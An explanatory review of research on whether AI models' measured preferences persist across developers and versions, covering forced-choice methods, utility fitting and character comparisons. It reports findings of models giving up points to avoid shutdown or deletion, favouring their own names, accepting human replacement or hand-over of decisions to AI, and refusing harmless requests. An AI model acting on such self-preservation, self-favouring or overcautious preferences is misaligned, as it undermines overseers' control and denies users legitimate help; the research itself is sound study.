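# Do findings about AI preferences hold across models, and what does that mean for shaping them?

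## What is a model's preference, and what would it mean for a finding about it to persist?

An AI model's preference is a stable tendency to choose one outcome, task or answer over another. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, show such tendencies when researchers repeatedly offer them the same kind of choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models pick one of two questions and answer it. The models readily chose questions that called for explaining a concept and avoided those that called for recommending a product.

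Findings like this one concern particular models, and developers replace their models quickly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose method several later studies borrow, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others. Anthropic's *Models overview* now suggests starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. Whether the older results still apply to models in use depends on how far preferences persist from one model to the next. The same is true of methods for changing a preference, which researchers usually develop on one model and would like to use on others.

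Here, the word "preference" does not imply experience. Wang and colleagues use it to mean a disposition to choose, which lets them leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, similarly say that a model behaves as if it had an ordering of the options, without drawing conclusions about the mechanism. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the usual rule for turning a language model's internal scores into a next word has the same mathematical form as an economist's model of a noisy chooser. Any model that generates text by that rule has "utilities" in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

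### Families, versions and snapshots

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has no settled way of answering questions. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of its own answers, which gives it much of its character. Preferences could come from either stage. Chawla and colleagues point out that both stages mix the values of many people, since the people who wrote the text disagreed with one another and the annotators who judge answers may apply different standards.

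A family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen. The boundary is partly commercial, since models from different developers can share a base model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested eight models, including two that share one, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes 3.

A version is one release within a family. It may come from fresh pretraining or only from further post-training, and outsiders often cannot tell which. A snapshot is a version whose weights, the numbers the network learned in training, stay fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees fixed weights for each model ID, with the caveat that changes to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers, can slightly alter behaviour. A product name carries no such guarantee. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-5.5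 Instant in May 2026 and kept the name. Nobody can exactly repeat a study that recorded only a product name like this.

### How a forced-choice test works

An instrument is a format for eliciting a preference, and the most common is the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world to the model, such as the model receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and ask which it would prefer. The model may answer only with the letter of one option.

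A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Many models also tend to favour an option because of its position, either first or second. Mazeika and colleagues therefore present each pair of outcomes to the model 20 times, ten times in each order, and count how often it chooses each one. If a model chooses the fall in poverty nine times out of ten when it is listed first and seven times out of ten when it is listed second, its choice frequency for that outcome is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

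If a model always takes the first option, each option ends up at 50% once both orders are counted. Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, with some evidence. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o took the first option in both orders, but it settled on one of the two when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. Buchanan and Foster found that most models put nearly all their probability on one label even when the two investment portfolios on offer were identical. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead treats a choice that flips with the order as a reaction to surface form that expresses no preference at all. On either view, the researcher has found no preference between the two options, although indifference is a result and a reaction to layout means the measurement failed.

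To get from frequencies to a scale, researchers need a model of noisy choice. The usual one derives from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also takes as its foundation. It treats the utility of each option, meaning its value on the model's own scale of choice, as a random quantity that varies from one trial to the next around a fixed average. The model picks whichever option has the higher utility on that trial. This gives the Thurstonian formula:

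P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses option x over option y. The options' average utilities are μx and μy. The standard deviations σx and σy measure how widely each utility varies around its average, and their squares are the variances. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from that curve falls below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. If the two utilities follow bell curves and vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The model chooses x whenever that difference is above zero, which gives the formula.

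Researchers adjust μ and σ until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones, then check the fit on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the favoured option in 92% of the held-back pairs, against 50% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Some studies instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes alongside Thurstone's. It replaces Φ with a logistic curve of nearly the same shape, and the choice of model makes little difference to what follows.

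### Direction, ranking and size

This example has three outcomes, A, B and C, and three models, with every σ equal to 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also fixes σ at 1 for its bank of 500 items. The denominator is then √2, or about 1.41. Model 1 gives A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 1, so it chooses A over B with probability Φ(1/1.41), or 76%. The other entries follow in the same way.

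| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of A, B, C | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0.1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Chooses A over B | 76% | 91% | 24% |
| Chooses B over C | 76% | 53% | 92% |
| Chooses A over C | 92% | 92% | 76% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The direction of a preference is which of two options a model chooses more than half the time. Models 1 and 2 agree in direction on all three pairs. Model 3 reverses A and B but still prefers both to C, so two of the three directions persist. Agreement in direction is the least demanding test of whether a finding persists, but direction can be hard to establish when the preference is weak. Twenty trials cannot distinguish model 2's 53% for B over C from chance, which would take roughly 1,200 trials. Fitted utilities estimate direction more reliably because they pool evidence from many pairs. Even so, a reversal close to 50%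 is poor evidence that the preference has changed.

The ranking is the order of all the options. Reversing one pair changes it, so most preferences can persist from one model to another even though the ranking changes. Researchers often summarise agreement between rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It is 1 for models 1 and 2, and 0.5 for models 1 and 3.

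Ranking a model's preferences assumes that they follow a single order. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single order can produce that cycle, and in nearly all the combinations of model and task they tested, the inconsistencies were larger than random noise around one order could explain. A mixture of several orders often predicted the choices better. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models, but they used other outcomes and mostly other models, so both results can be true. Where a model's choices do come from a mixture of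 orders, a published ranking is an average that could stay the same while those orders change.

Size is how strong the preference is. Models 1 and 2 both rank A above B and B above C, but B is halfway between A and C for model 1 and barely better than C for model 2. Suppose each model values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their chances. Model 1 would then give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were above 50%, whereas model 2 would do so if it were above 5%. An exchange rate, which is how much of one outcome a model treats as worth a unit of another, also depends on size, so it can't be worked out from a ranking alone.

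Buchanan and Foster's results show the distinction in real models. They had twelve models choose between portfolios and estimated a risk-aversion parameter β for each, the weight the model puts on risk relative to expected return. All twelve were risk averse, so the direction held throughout, but the size ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, nearly a factor of four. That gap is wide enough to reverse some choices. Their formula scores a portfolio as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ and σ here are its expected return and standard deviation in per cent. Suppose one portfolio has a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30%. At the estimated values of β, Qwen would favour the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one, so knowing only that language models are risk averse would not be enough to predict either model's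 choice.

Size is also the hardest of the three to compare. The formula fixes utilities only relative to the noise, so two models' utilities need a common scale before they can be compared. The comparison also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Near zero, models 1 and 2 would both choose A over B and B over C every time, and the difference between them would disappear from the data. Mazeika and colleagues add that models may have different beliefs about the world. A model that assumes a cure for cancer already exists may give the news of one a low utility. Even within a single model, size is less stable than order. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the order of the original pair tended to hold while the strength of the preference shifted.

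### Baseline consistency and response consistency

These comparisons test baseline consistency, which means that different models have the same preference before anyone intervenes. Response consistency means that different models change in the same way in response to the same intervention, such as an added instruction, a round of training or a direct change to the model's internal activity. Models can show either kind of consistency without the other.

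Models 1 and 2 start with the same ranking. If a sentence praising B raises B's utility by 1.5 in model 1 and lowers it by 0.6 in model 2, B moves to the top of model 1's ranking and to the bottom of model 2's. Models 1 and 3 rank different options first, but an instruction that adds 3 to C's utility in each would put C first in both. Something like the first case occurs in practice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares how often 30 models choose a long-term option over a short-term one under eight framings of the scenario, and the effect of a framing can change sign from one model family to another.

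Response consistency also depends on the scale. Suppose the utility of B rises by 1 in both models 1 and 2. The response is identical when measured in utilities, but it differs in choice frequencies. Model 1 goes from choosing A over B 76% of the time to 50%, so it no longer prefers A, while model 2 goes from 91% to 74% and still strongly prefers A.

Even a successful experiment on one model cannot establish response consistency. Two studies, one by Mazeika and colleagues and one by Buchanan and Foster, successfully used further training to move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but both used Llama 3.1 8B.

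### Four changes a finding may have to survive

A claim that a preference persists is incomplete unless it specifies what change the preference persists through. The most obvious change is to another model family, as when a result found in GPT models also appears in Claude or Qwen. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of different models become more similar as the models become more capable. Another change is to a later version in the same family, which a company faces when its supplier retires the model it uses.

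Researchers can measure the same model's preferences with a different instrument. They might ask for an exchange rate outright, or make an option's stated drawback worse step by step until the model stops choosing it. Rewording the questions is a smaller change than switching instruments. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages and altered the punctuation and option labels, but every variant was still a forced choice. Hung presented the same 15 outcomes to models through five instruments and found that most of what distinguished one model from another changed with the instrument.

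The last factor is the deployment context, the task a model is doing when it makes a choice. A model's preference between two described outcomes may not appear when it is writing a news article that touches on both. Wang and colleagues partly address this by making models carry out the task they pick, though the researchers still set up the choice.

Several of these changes often happen at once. Hung criticizes earlier studies for differing in their models, outcomes and instruments together, so that when the results of two studies conflict, a reader cannot identify the cause. Hung's design holds the outcomes and models fixed while varying the instrument, but it uses only one deployment context.

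## How similar are the preferences of models from different developers?

Models from different developers mostly agree about which outcomes are very good or very bad, and about the general character an assistant should have. They agree less when the options are close in value, or when choosing one good thing means giving up another.

### Agreement about outcomes

Two models can share preferences only if each has some, so Mazeika and colleagues first tested coherence, meaning how well a single set of utilities accounts for a model's choices. They ran their forced-choice test on 23 models, 18 of them open-weight, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The more capable the model, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices held back from the fitting. This accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic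 subjects that researchers often use as a rough measure of capability.

GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92% of those choices, and the model was also decisive. On the average pair, 90.3% of its answers went to the option it chose more often. The figure for random answers was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers usually don't split evenly.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities converge as capability rises. They compared pairs of models using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of utilities are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Pairs of capable models had higher similarities than pairs of weak ones. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and calculated how much the utility of each outcome varied within the group. The average variation fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.976.

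Both results first appeared in the February 2025 preprint by Mazeika and colleagues and are unchanged in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. But the correlation between capability and a preference for non-coercive power fell from 0.33 in the preprint to 0.12 in the conference version.

The figure of −0.976 probably makes the trend look more regular than it is. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, so their averages cannot differ much, and the points would fall close to a smooth curve in any case.

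Noise could also explain part of the convergence. Weak models choose less coherently, so more of the variation in their fitted utilities is noise. This noise is unrelated across models, so it lowers the measured correlation between them. Suppose the true preferences of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If only 30% of the variation in each model's measured utilities reflects its preferences, the measured correlation will be 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. At 90%, it will be 0.72. Capable models would then look more alike than weak ones even if their true preferences were equally similar, and the similarity scores alone cannot rule this out.

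The similarity comparison also covers only the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT families. It includes no Claude, Gemini or Grok models, so it doesn't show whether the models of all the leading developers converge. Mazeika and colleagues did include Grok 2 in a test on 150 US policy proposals. Most of the models' utilities were close together compared with those of US politicians, although Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' answers.

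*Do LLMs Have Desires?* later repeated the forced-choice experiment on outcomes with a range of recent models and also reported preferences that were "generally pretty similar" and matched common sense. For example, the models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer and valued human lives above animal ones. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks people, companies and countries instead of the original 500 outcomes, so it cannot show whether the convergence has continued.

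### Agreement about character

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared nine models, each from a different developer, on 144 character traits. In each trial, the researchers gave a model two traits, such as "structured" and "poetic", and told it to adopt one for the conversation without saying which. A judge model, GLM-4.5 Air, read the reply and decided which trait the model had picked. Each model went through 10,256 trials, so each trait appeared in about 142. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from their wins and losses.

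The rank correlation between two models' trait rankings averaged 0.763 across all 36 pairs. It was lowest for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini, at 0.636, and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, at 0.906. Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and none ranked it lower than ninth. Every model placed "foolish" and "sycophantic" in its bottom 15.

The models differed most over traits in the middle of the ranking. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was about 9 places for the traits they expressed most, about 16 for those they expressed least, and 22.5 for those ranked 51st to 100th. For "poetic" it was 36.8. It would have been about 41.6 if every model had ranked the traits at random, so the models hardly agreed on how poetic to be.

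Part of this pattern comes from averaging ranks. A trait can average close to first place only if nearly every model ranks it near the top. A trait can average 72nd because every model ranks it in the middle, or because half rank it high and half rank it low. Several models' ratings also bunch together near the centre, where a small difference in rating can move a trait many places.

The ratings show that some of the disagreement is real. On a scale where 1,000 is neutral, creative traits, such as "poetic" and "playful", had an average rating of 757 in GPT-5.1 but were close to neutral in the models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. On the usual chess scale, a trait rated 757 would win about 20% of its contests with a neutral trait. All nine models still rated creative traits below traits typical of an assistant, such as "precise" and "methodical", though the size of the gap varied.

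Using one judge for all nine models may have inflated the agreement. If GLM-4.5 Air tends to label any tidy answer as structured, that would shift every model's ranking in the same direction. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could be biased, and they chose a base model to reduce the risk. They also tested only single replies, mostly from the smaller and cheaper models in each family.

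Krishna and colleagues put an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, through the same test. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.831 with GPT-5.1's, although "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. GPT-5.1 was therefore closer in character to Claude Haiku 4.5, a competitor's model from about the same time, than to OpenAI's earlier model.

### A common bias with different targets

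Models can also share a rule that leads them to different choices. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments to test whether eight models favour themselves. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, with a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and had to write one of the names after each word. On their public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured their own names. Between 87% and 98% of their answers paired their own name with a pleasant word or the rival's with an unpleasant one.

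GPT-4o's bias disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the model through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers. It favoured its own name in 51% of answers against Claude and 53% against Gemini, which is consistent with chance. This is probably because the chat website gives the model a hidden instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API does not. When the researchers added one line telling GPT-4o what it was, the figures rose to 91% and 94%. When they told it that it was the rival, it favoured its real name in fewer than 1% of answers.

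Lehr and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from four more families: Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. In each case, the model preferred itself when given its true identity, and a false identity weakened or reversed that preference. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a false identity reversed the model's preference for itself over Claude, but only reduced its preference for itself over GPT to about chance.

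To test whether the models were just role-playing their assigned identities, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to be neutral and unbiased. This barely changed the results. The bias also affected more realistic decisions. When these two models evaluated job applicants, security software and medical chatbots, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. For example, a model told it was ChatGPT tended to prefer an applicant who had praised ChatGPT.

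Models from several families tend to favour whichever model the prompt says they are. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both do this, so they disagree about whether GPT or Claude is better. A study that compared only their rankings of AI companies would miss this shared tendency. The experiments are better evidence that models respond alike to an instruction than that they start with the same preferences, because the same one-line instruction moved models from several families in the same direction. GPT-4o had no measurable preference between the names until the prompt gave it an identity.

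### Views about the future of AI

In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about AI strategy and the long-term future, including how to run a leading AI laboratory and how to allocate philanthropic money. The models gave similar answers to many questions. They were relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, sometimes even without the humans' consent. They generally accepted people handing decisions over to AI systems if the welfare gains were large enough. Most rejected bargains with rogue AIs and preferred a world with several centres of power to one dominated by a single AI.

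The models differed over how large the gains in welfare had to be. They disagreed more sharply over human authority, where Anthropic's models in particular differed from the others, and over how to enforce a pause in AI development.

Gundlach describes the evaluation as exploratory. It took about two weeks, cost less than $20 to run and relied on code written by language models. Gundlach also used one of those models, Astra, to refine the wording of the questions, and still plans to test how robust the answers are. The agreement is therefore a reason to do a larger study, but relying on any single answer would be risky. The pattern fits the results on character, where models agreed on the direction of a preference but differed over how far to take it.

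### Disagreement when values conflict

Developers write specifications that describe how their models should behave. A specification may ask a model to be helpful and to avoid harm without saying what to do when the two conflict. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 user queries that each put two values in conflict. They drew the values from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic researchers had previously found in Claude's conversations.

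One query asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed the need for profit. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the queries. Other models, mostly versions of Claude, scored how each response treated a given value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The standard deviation of the 12 scores measured how much the models disagreed.

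At least two models differed meaningfully in nearly three-quarters of the scenarios (more than 220,000). In nearly a quarter (more than 70,000), the split was much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

The larger of these figures uses a threshold that is easy to meet, since 12 models form 66 pairs and a difference within any one pair is enough. The standard deviation is also sensitive to a single unusual model. If eleven models scored 6 and one scored 0, it would be about 1.7, compared with 3 if the models were split evenly between those scores. Some models were often outliers, which Zhang and colleagues defined as scoring significantly differently from at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 was the most frequent outlier, partly because it answered requests that other models treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next, partly because it sometimes refused harmless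 requests.

Zhang and colleagues also designed the scenarios to make it hard to satisfy both values, so their percentages don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use. Because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the scoring, the results may reflect distinctions that matter more to Claude than to other models.

Even so, some of the differences between models varied by developer. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, Claude models gave more weight than others to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok emphasised emotional depth more. There was no such pattern for business effectiveness, personal growth or social equity, and even models from the same developer could differ on these.

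The models also differed in how often and how they refused. Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, but usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of refusing without elaboration. The differences were smaller for the gravest harms, and every model refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming.

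Models disagreed most often where the guidelines were hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification, and all five models violated it 5 to 13 times as often in the high-disagreement scenarios as in the rest. In many of these cases, two principles contradicted each other or the text allowed several readings. For example, assuming that a user means well can conflict with withholding risky information.

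*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* uses the same data to rank each model's values, then tests whether the ranking predicts what the model does in new situations. The rankings sometimes did, but not consistently. A statement such as "Claude puts ethics before efficiency" is therefore best understood as describing a tendency across many scenarios, which may not hold in a new one.

### Disagreement about price

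Another way to test a preference is to see what a model will give up for it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families play a game in which the goal was to score as many points as possible. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, which was a loss of computing power, restrictions on the model's capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought a reward of free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at each of 11 penalty or reward intensities, from 0 to 10.

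A model that weighs the penalty against the points should take the 3 points when the penalty is mild and give them up when it is severe. Mikaelson and colleagues found a statistically significant trend in the model's choices as intensity increased in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward. Only five combinations (10.4%) met their stricter standard for a coherent preference, which required the choices to change by a large enough amount and steadily in one direction. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations (54.2%). The paper's introduction still gives an older figure of 8.3%, or four combinations, for coherent preferences.

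These numbers reflect both whether a model responds to a penalty at all and whether different models respond at the same level of penalty. The switching points, where the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of taking the 3 points, help separate the two. This table shows them for the five models that responded to the threat of deletion.

| Model | Switching point for deletion | Switching point for shutdown |
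|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.89 | None; mostly gave up the points even at 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 12.32, beyond the end of the scale |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.50 | None; no change at any intensity |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.50 | 2.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.49 |

All five models, which come from three developers, would give up points to avoid a serious threat of deletion, but they differed in how likely deletion had to be before they did so. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points as soon as there was any threat, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only once the chance of deletion reached 50%. These two Claude models differed as much as any two models from different developers.

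For the shutdown threat, even the direction of the effect differed between models. At an intensity of 5, the fitted curves imply that GPT-5 would take the 3 points about 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 9% of the time. The other three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) showed no trade-off for either threat.

The 10.4% figure probably understates how many of these models have a systematic preference. With 50 runs at each intensity, a choice frequency near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone can interrupt a steady trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other as restrictions on its capabilities increased, but its response counted as weak because the change was uneven. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its points, so a model that takes 3 points every time may be following that instruction, which would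 itself be a consistent preference.

This also helps reconcile the result with the high coherence Mazeika and colleagues found. Many pairs from their 500 outcomes are easy choices, such as $10 or a fall in global poverty. Mikaelson and colleagues looked for the exact point where a choice flips, and finding it requires more precise and stable utilities.

*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, a smaller study of everyday tasks, offered GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of tasks from a set of twelve and computed a rating for each task. The ratings had the same signs in both models, so both leaned towards the same tasks and away from the same ones. The sizes of the ratings sometimes differed substantially. Two models and twelve tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result matches the pattern for character traits and for deletion.

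### What a high correlation can hide

Models from different developers agree most reliably when the options have an obvious order, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. They also tend to prefer an organised, analytical manner and to be reluctant to help with a few grave harms. They agree much less on other matters of style, how readily to refuse a request, how to balance fairness against profit, and how much to give up to avoid shutdown. Hung's comparison of five tests suggests that some of these differences may come from the test as much as from the model.

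An average correlation gives little indication of such differences. With 144 traits, even Krishna and colleagues' seemingly high mean of 0.763 corresponds to a typical gap of 29 places between two models' rankings of the same trait. If the underlying scores follow bell curves, two models with that correlation would rank about 22% of trait pairs in opposite orders.

A large change in a single preference can almost disappear from the total. The formula for the rank correlation is:

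ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of traits, d is the difference between a trait's two ranks, and Σ means the sum over all traits. "Poetic" fell 95 places between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which, with 144 traits, lowers the correlation by 6 × 95² / (144 × 20,735), or about 0.02. Someone who used GPT-4o to write verse could therefore notice a great difference in GPT-5.1, even though the overall correlation is high, at 0.831.

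The same thing can happen with a whole group of preferences. Suppose two models assign identical utilities to 450 outcomes and exactly opposite ones to the other 50. If all the utilities are equally far from zero, the cosine similarity is 0.80. If the 50 opposite utilities are half as large as the rest, it rises to 0.95. Those 50 outcomes could include every outcome about the rights of AI systems, or every comparison between countries. Reversals are also most likely among weaker preferences, since models agree most at the extremes.

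The result also depends on the choice of items. A researcher could raise the correlation between two models by adding more outcomes they already agree on, such as asteroid impacts. Zhang and colleagues chose scenarios in which values conflict and found far more disagreement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most similar characters of any pair that Krishna and colleagues compared, with a correlation of 0.906. But in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, which used other versions, Claude models refused far more often than OpenAI's did. A company that switched between the two families because of that correlation might find that the new model sounds much like the old one but refuses different requests.

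## How much do preferences change from one version of a model to the next?

The tasks that Claude models avoid have stayed much the same across recent versions. The tasks they favour have changed more, and so has their manner with users. Most of the evidence concerns Claude, because Anthropic repeats similar tests on successive models and publishes the results. Krishna and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and also found broad agreement, with a few large changes.

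### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compares how Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 respond to users. Sonnet and Opus are separate lines of Claude models, so Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are the only successive versions in the study.

The researchers took the list of 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues used and grouped those with similar meanings by hand into 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in which the user had asked for something subjective, such as advice about a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of the three models and 20 languages.

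A Claude model read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and Anthropic controlled for all three. Without these controls, Opus could look more rigorous than Sonnet just because people took business plans to Opus and personal troubles to Sonnet.

The last step was dimensionality reduction, which replaces many variables with a few that summarise how they vary together. For example, warm replies tended to be encouraging and were less often rigorous, so one scale from warmth to rigour can replace many separate labels. Anthropic kept four scales, or axes: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution. The candour-to-execution axis runs from being open about uncertainty to giving a polished, confident answer. A model's position on an axis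 is the average score of its conversations, measured in standard deviations (σ) from the average for all conversations.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | 0.14σ towards deference | 0.09σ towards deference | 0.24σ towards caution |
| Warmth to rigour | 0.17σ towards warmth | 0.10σ towards rigour | About 0.07σ towards rigour |
| Depth to brevity | 0.14σ towards brevity | 0.08σ towards brevity | 0.23σ towards depth |

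The 0.07σ is an estimate based on the three models' positions on an axis, which should sum to roughly zero because each model contributed the same number of conversations. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three, but the two Opus models are close together on these numbers.

Opus 4.7 more often warned users about risks they hadn't asked about, challenged false assumptions and explained its reasoning. Opus 4.6 got to the point and kept to the request. Sonnet 4.6 joked more and was quicker to praise users' ideas.

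Version and product line affected different axes. Opus 4.7 is 0.33σ more cautious than Opus 4.6 and 0.31σ further towards depth, but the two are about equally warm. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are close on caution and depth but 0.27σ apart on warmth.

### Why a small average shift can matter

Anthropic notes that these differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. Based on the positions in the table, the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in where conversations fall between deference and caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time, so a user could not tell the two apart from one exchange.

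The effect is easier to see at the extremes. On the same assumption, 1.8% of Opus 4.6's conversations would be more than two standard deviations to the cautious side of the overall average, compared with 3.9% of Opus 4.7's. That would be about 21,000 more very cautious conversations in every million, and Claude has millions of conversations a day. Over that many users, differences between individual conversations mostly cancel out, but a shift in the model's average remains because it is in the same direction each time.

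However, the four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Two versions could therefore match on all four and still express different values. Depth and brevity could also appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution, so a shift towards one end of an axis doesn't necessarily mean less of the other.

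The averages also weight all 20 languages equally, regardless of how much each is used. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so people who use Claude in only one language may notice a different change from the one in the table.

Sonnet 4.6 labelled the replies, including its own. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 translated conversations, but did not rule out a remaining bias between languages. The profiles match impressions of the models, such as users' comments that Opus 4.7 hedges more. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, because the profiles largely match Anthropic's earlier descriptions.

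### Which tasks Claude models choose and avoid

Users choose the topics of those conversations, so the conversations cannot show what a model would choose to work on. Anthropic tests this and reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their capabilities and risks. Anthropic first included a welfare assessment, with a section on task preferences, in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.

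By April 2026, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test used 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Most reflected everyday uses such as coding and writing, and 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic then converted the choices into Elo ratings. It has since run much the same test on later models, and this table shows results for four successive versions of Opus.

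| Model | Among the 20 highest-rated tasks | Among the 20 lowest-rated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | High-stakes practical help, inventing fictional worlds, expert explanations | Revenge and harassment, sabotage, hacking |
| Opus 4.7 | AI alignment and introspection, hard debugging and proofs, urgent creative and technical work | Revenge and harassment, sabotage, covert surveillance |
| Opus 4.8 | Urgent debugging, mathematical and statistical reasoning, technical explanations | Revenge and harassment, covert sabotage, breaking into accounts |
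| Opus 5 | Tightly constrained mathematics and creative writing, AI alignment and self-reports | Covert sabotage, harassment presented as justice, hate propaganda |

The lowest-rated tasks barely change. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, at least 80% of that model's 50 most avoided tasks were also in the bottom tenth for each of the other models tested. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

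This is strong evidence that the aversion recurs, but weaker evidence that it would persist by itself. Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Opus 4.8 that its training directly aims to make models averse to harm. If each version goes through similar training, the same aversion will reappear whether or not anything else carries over from the previous version.

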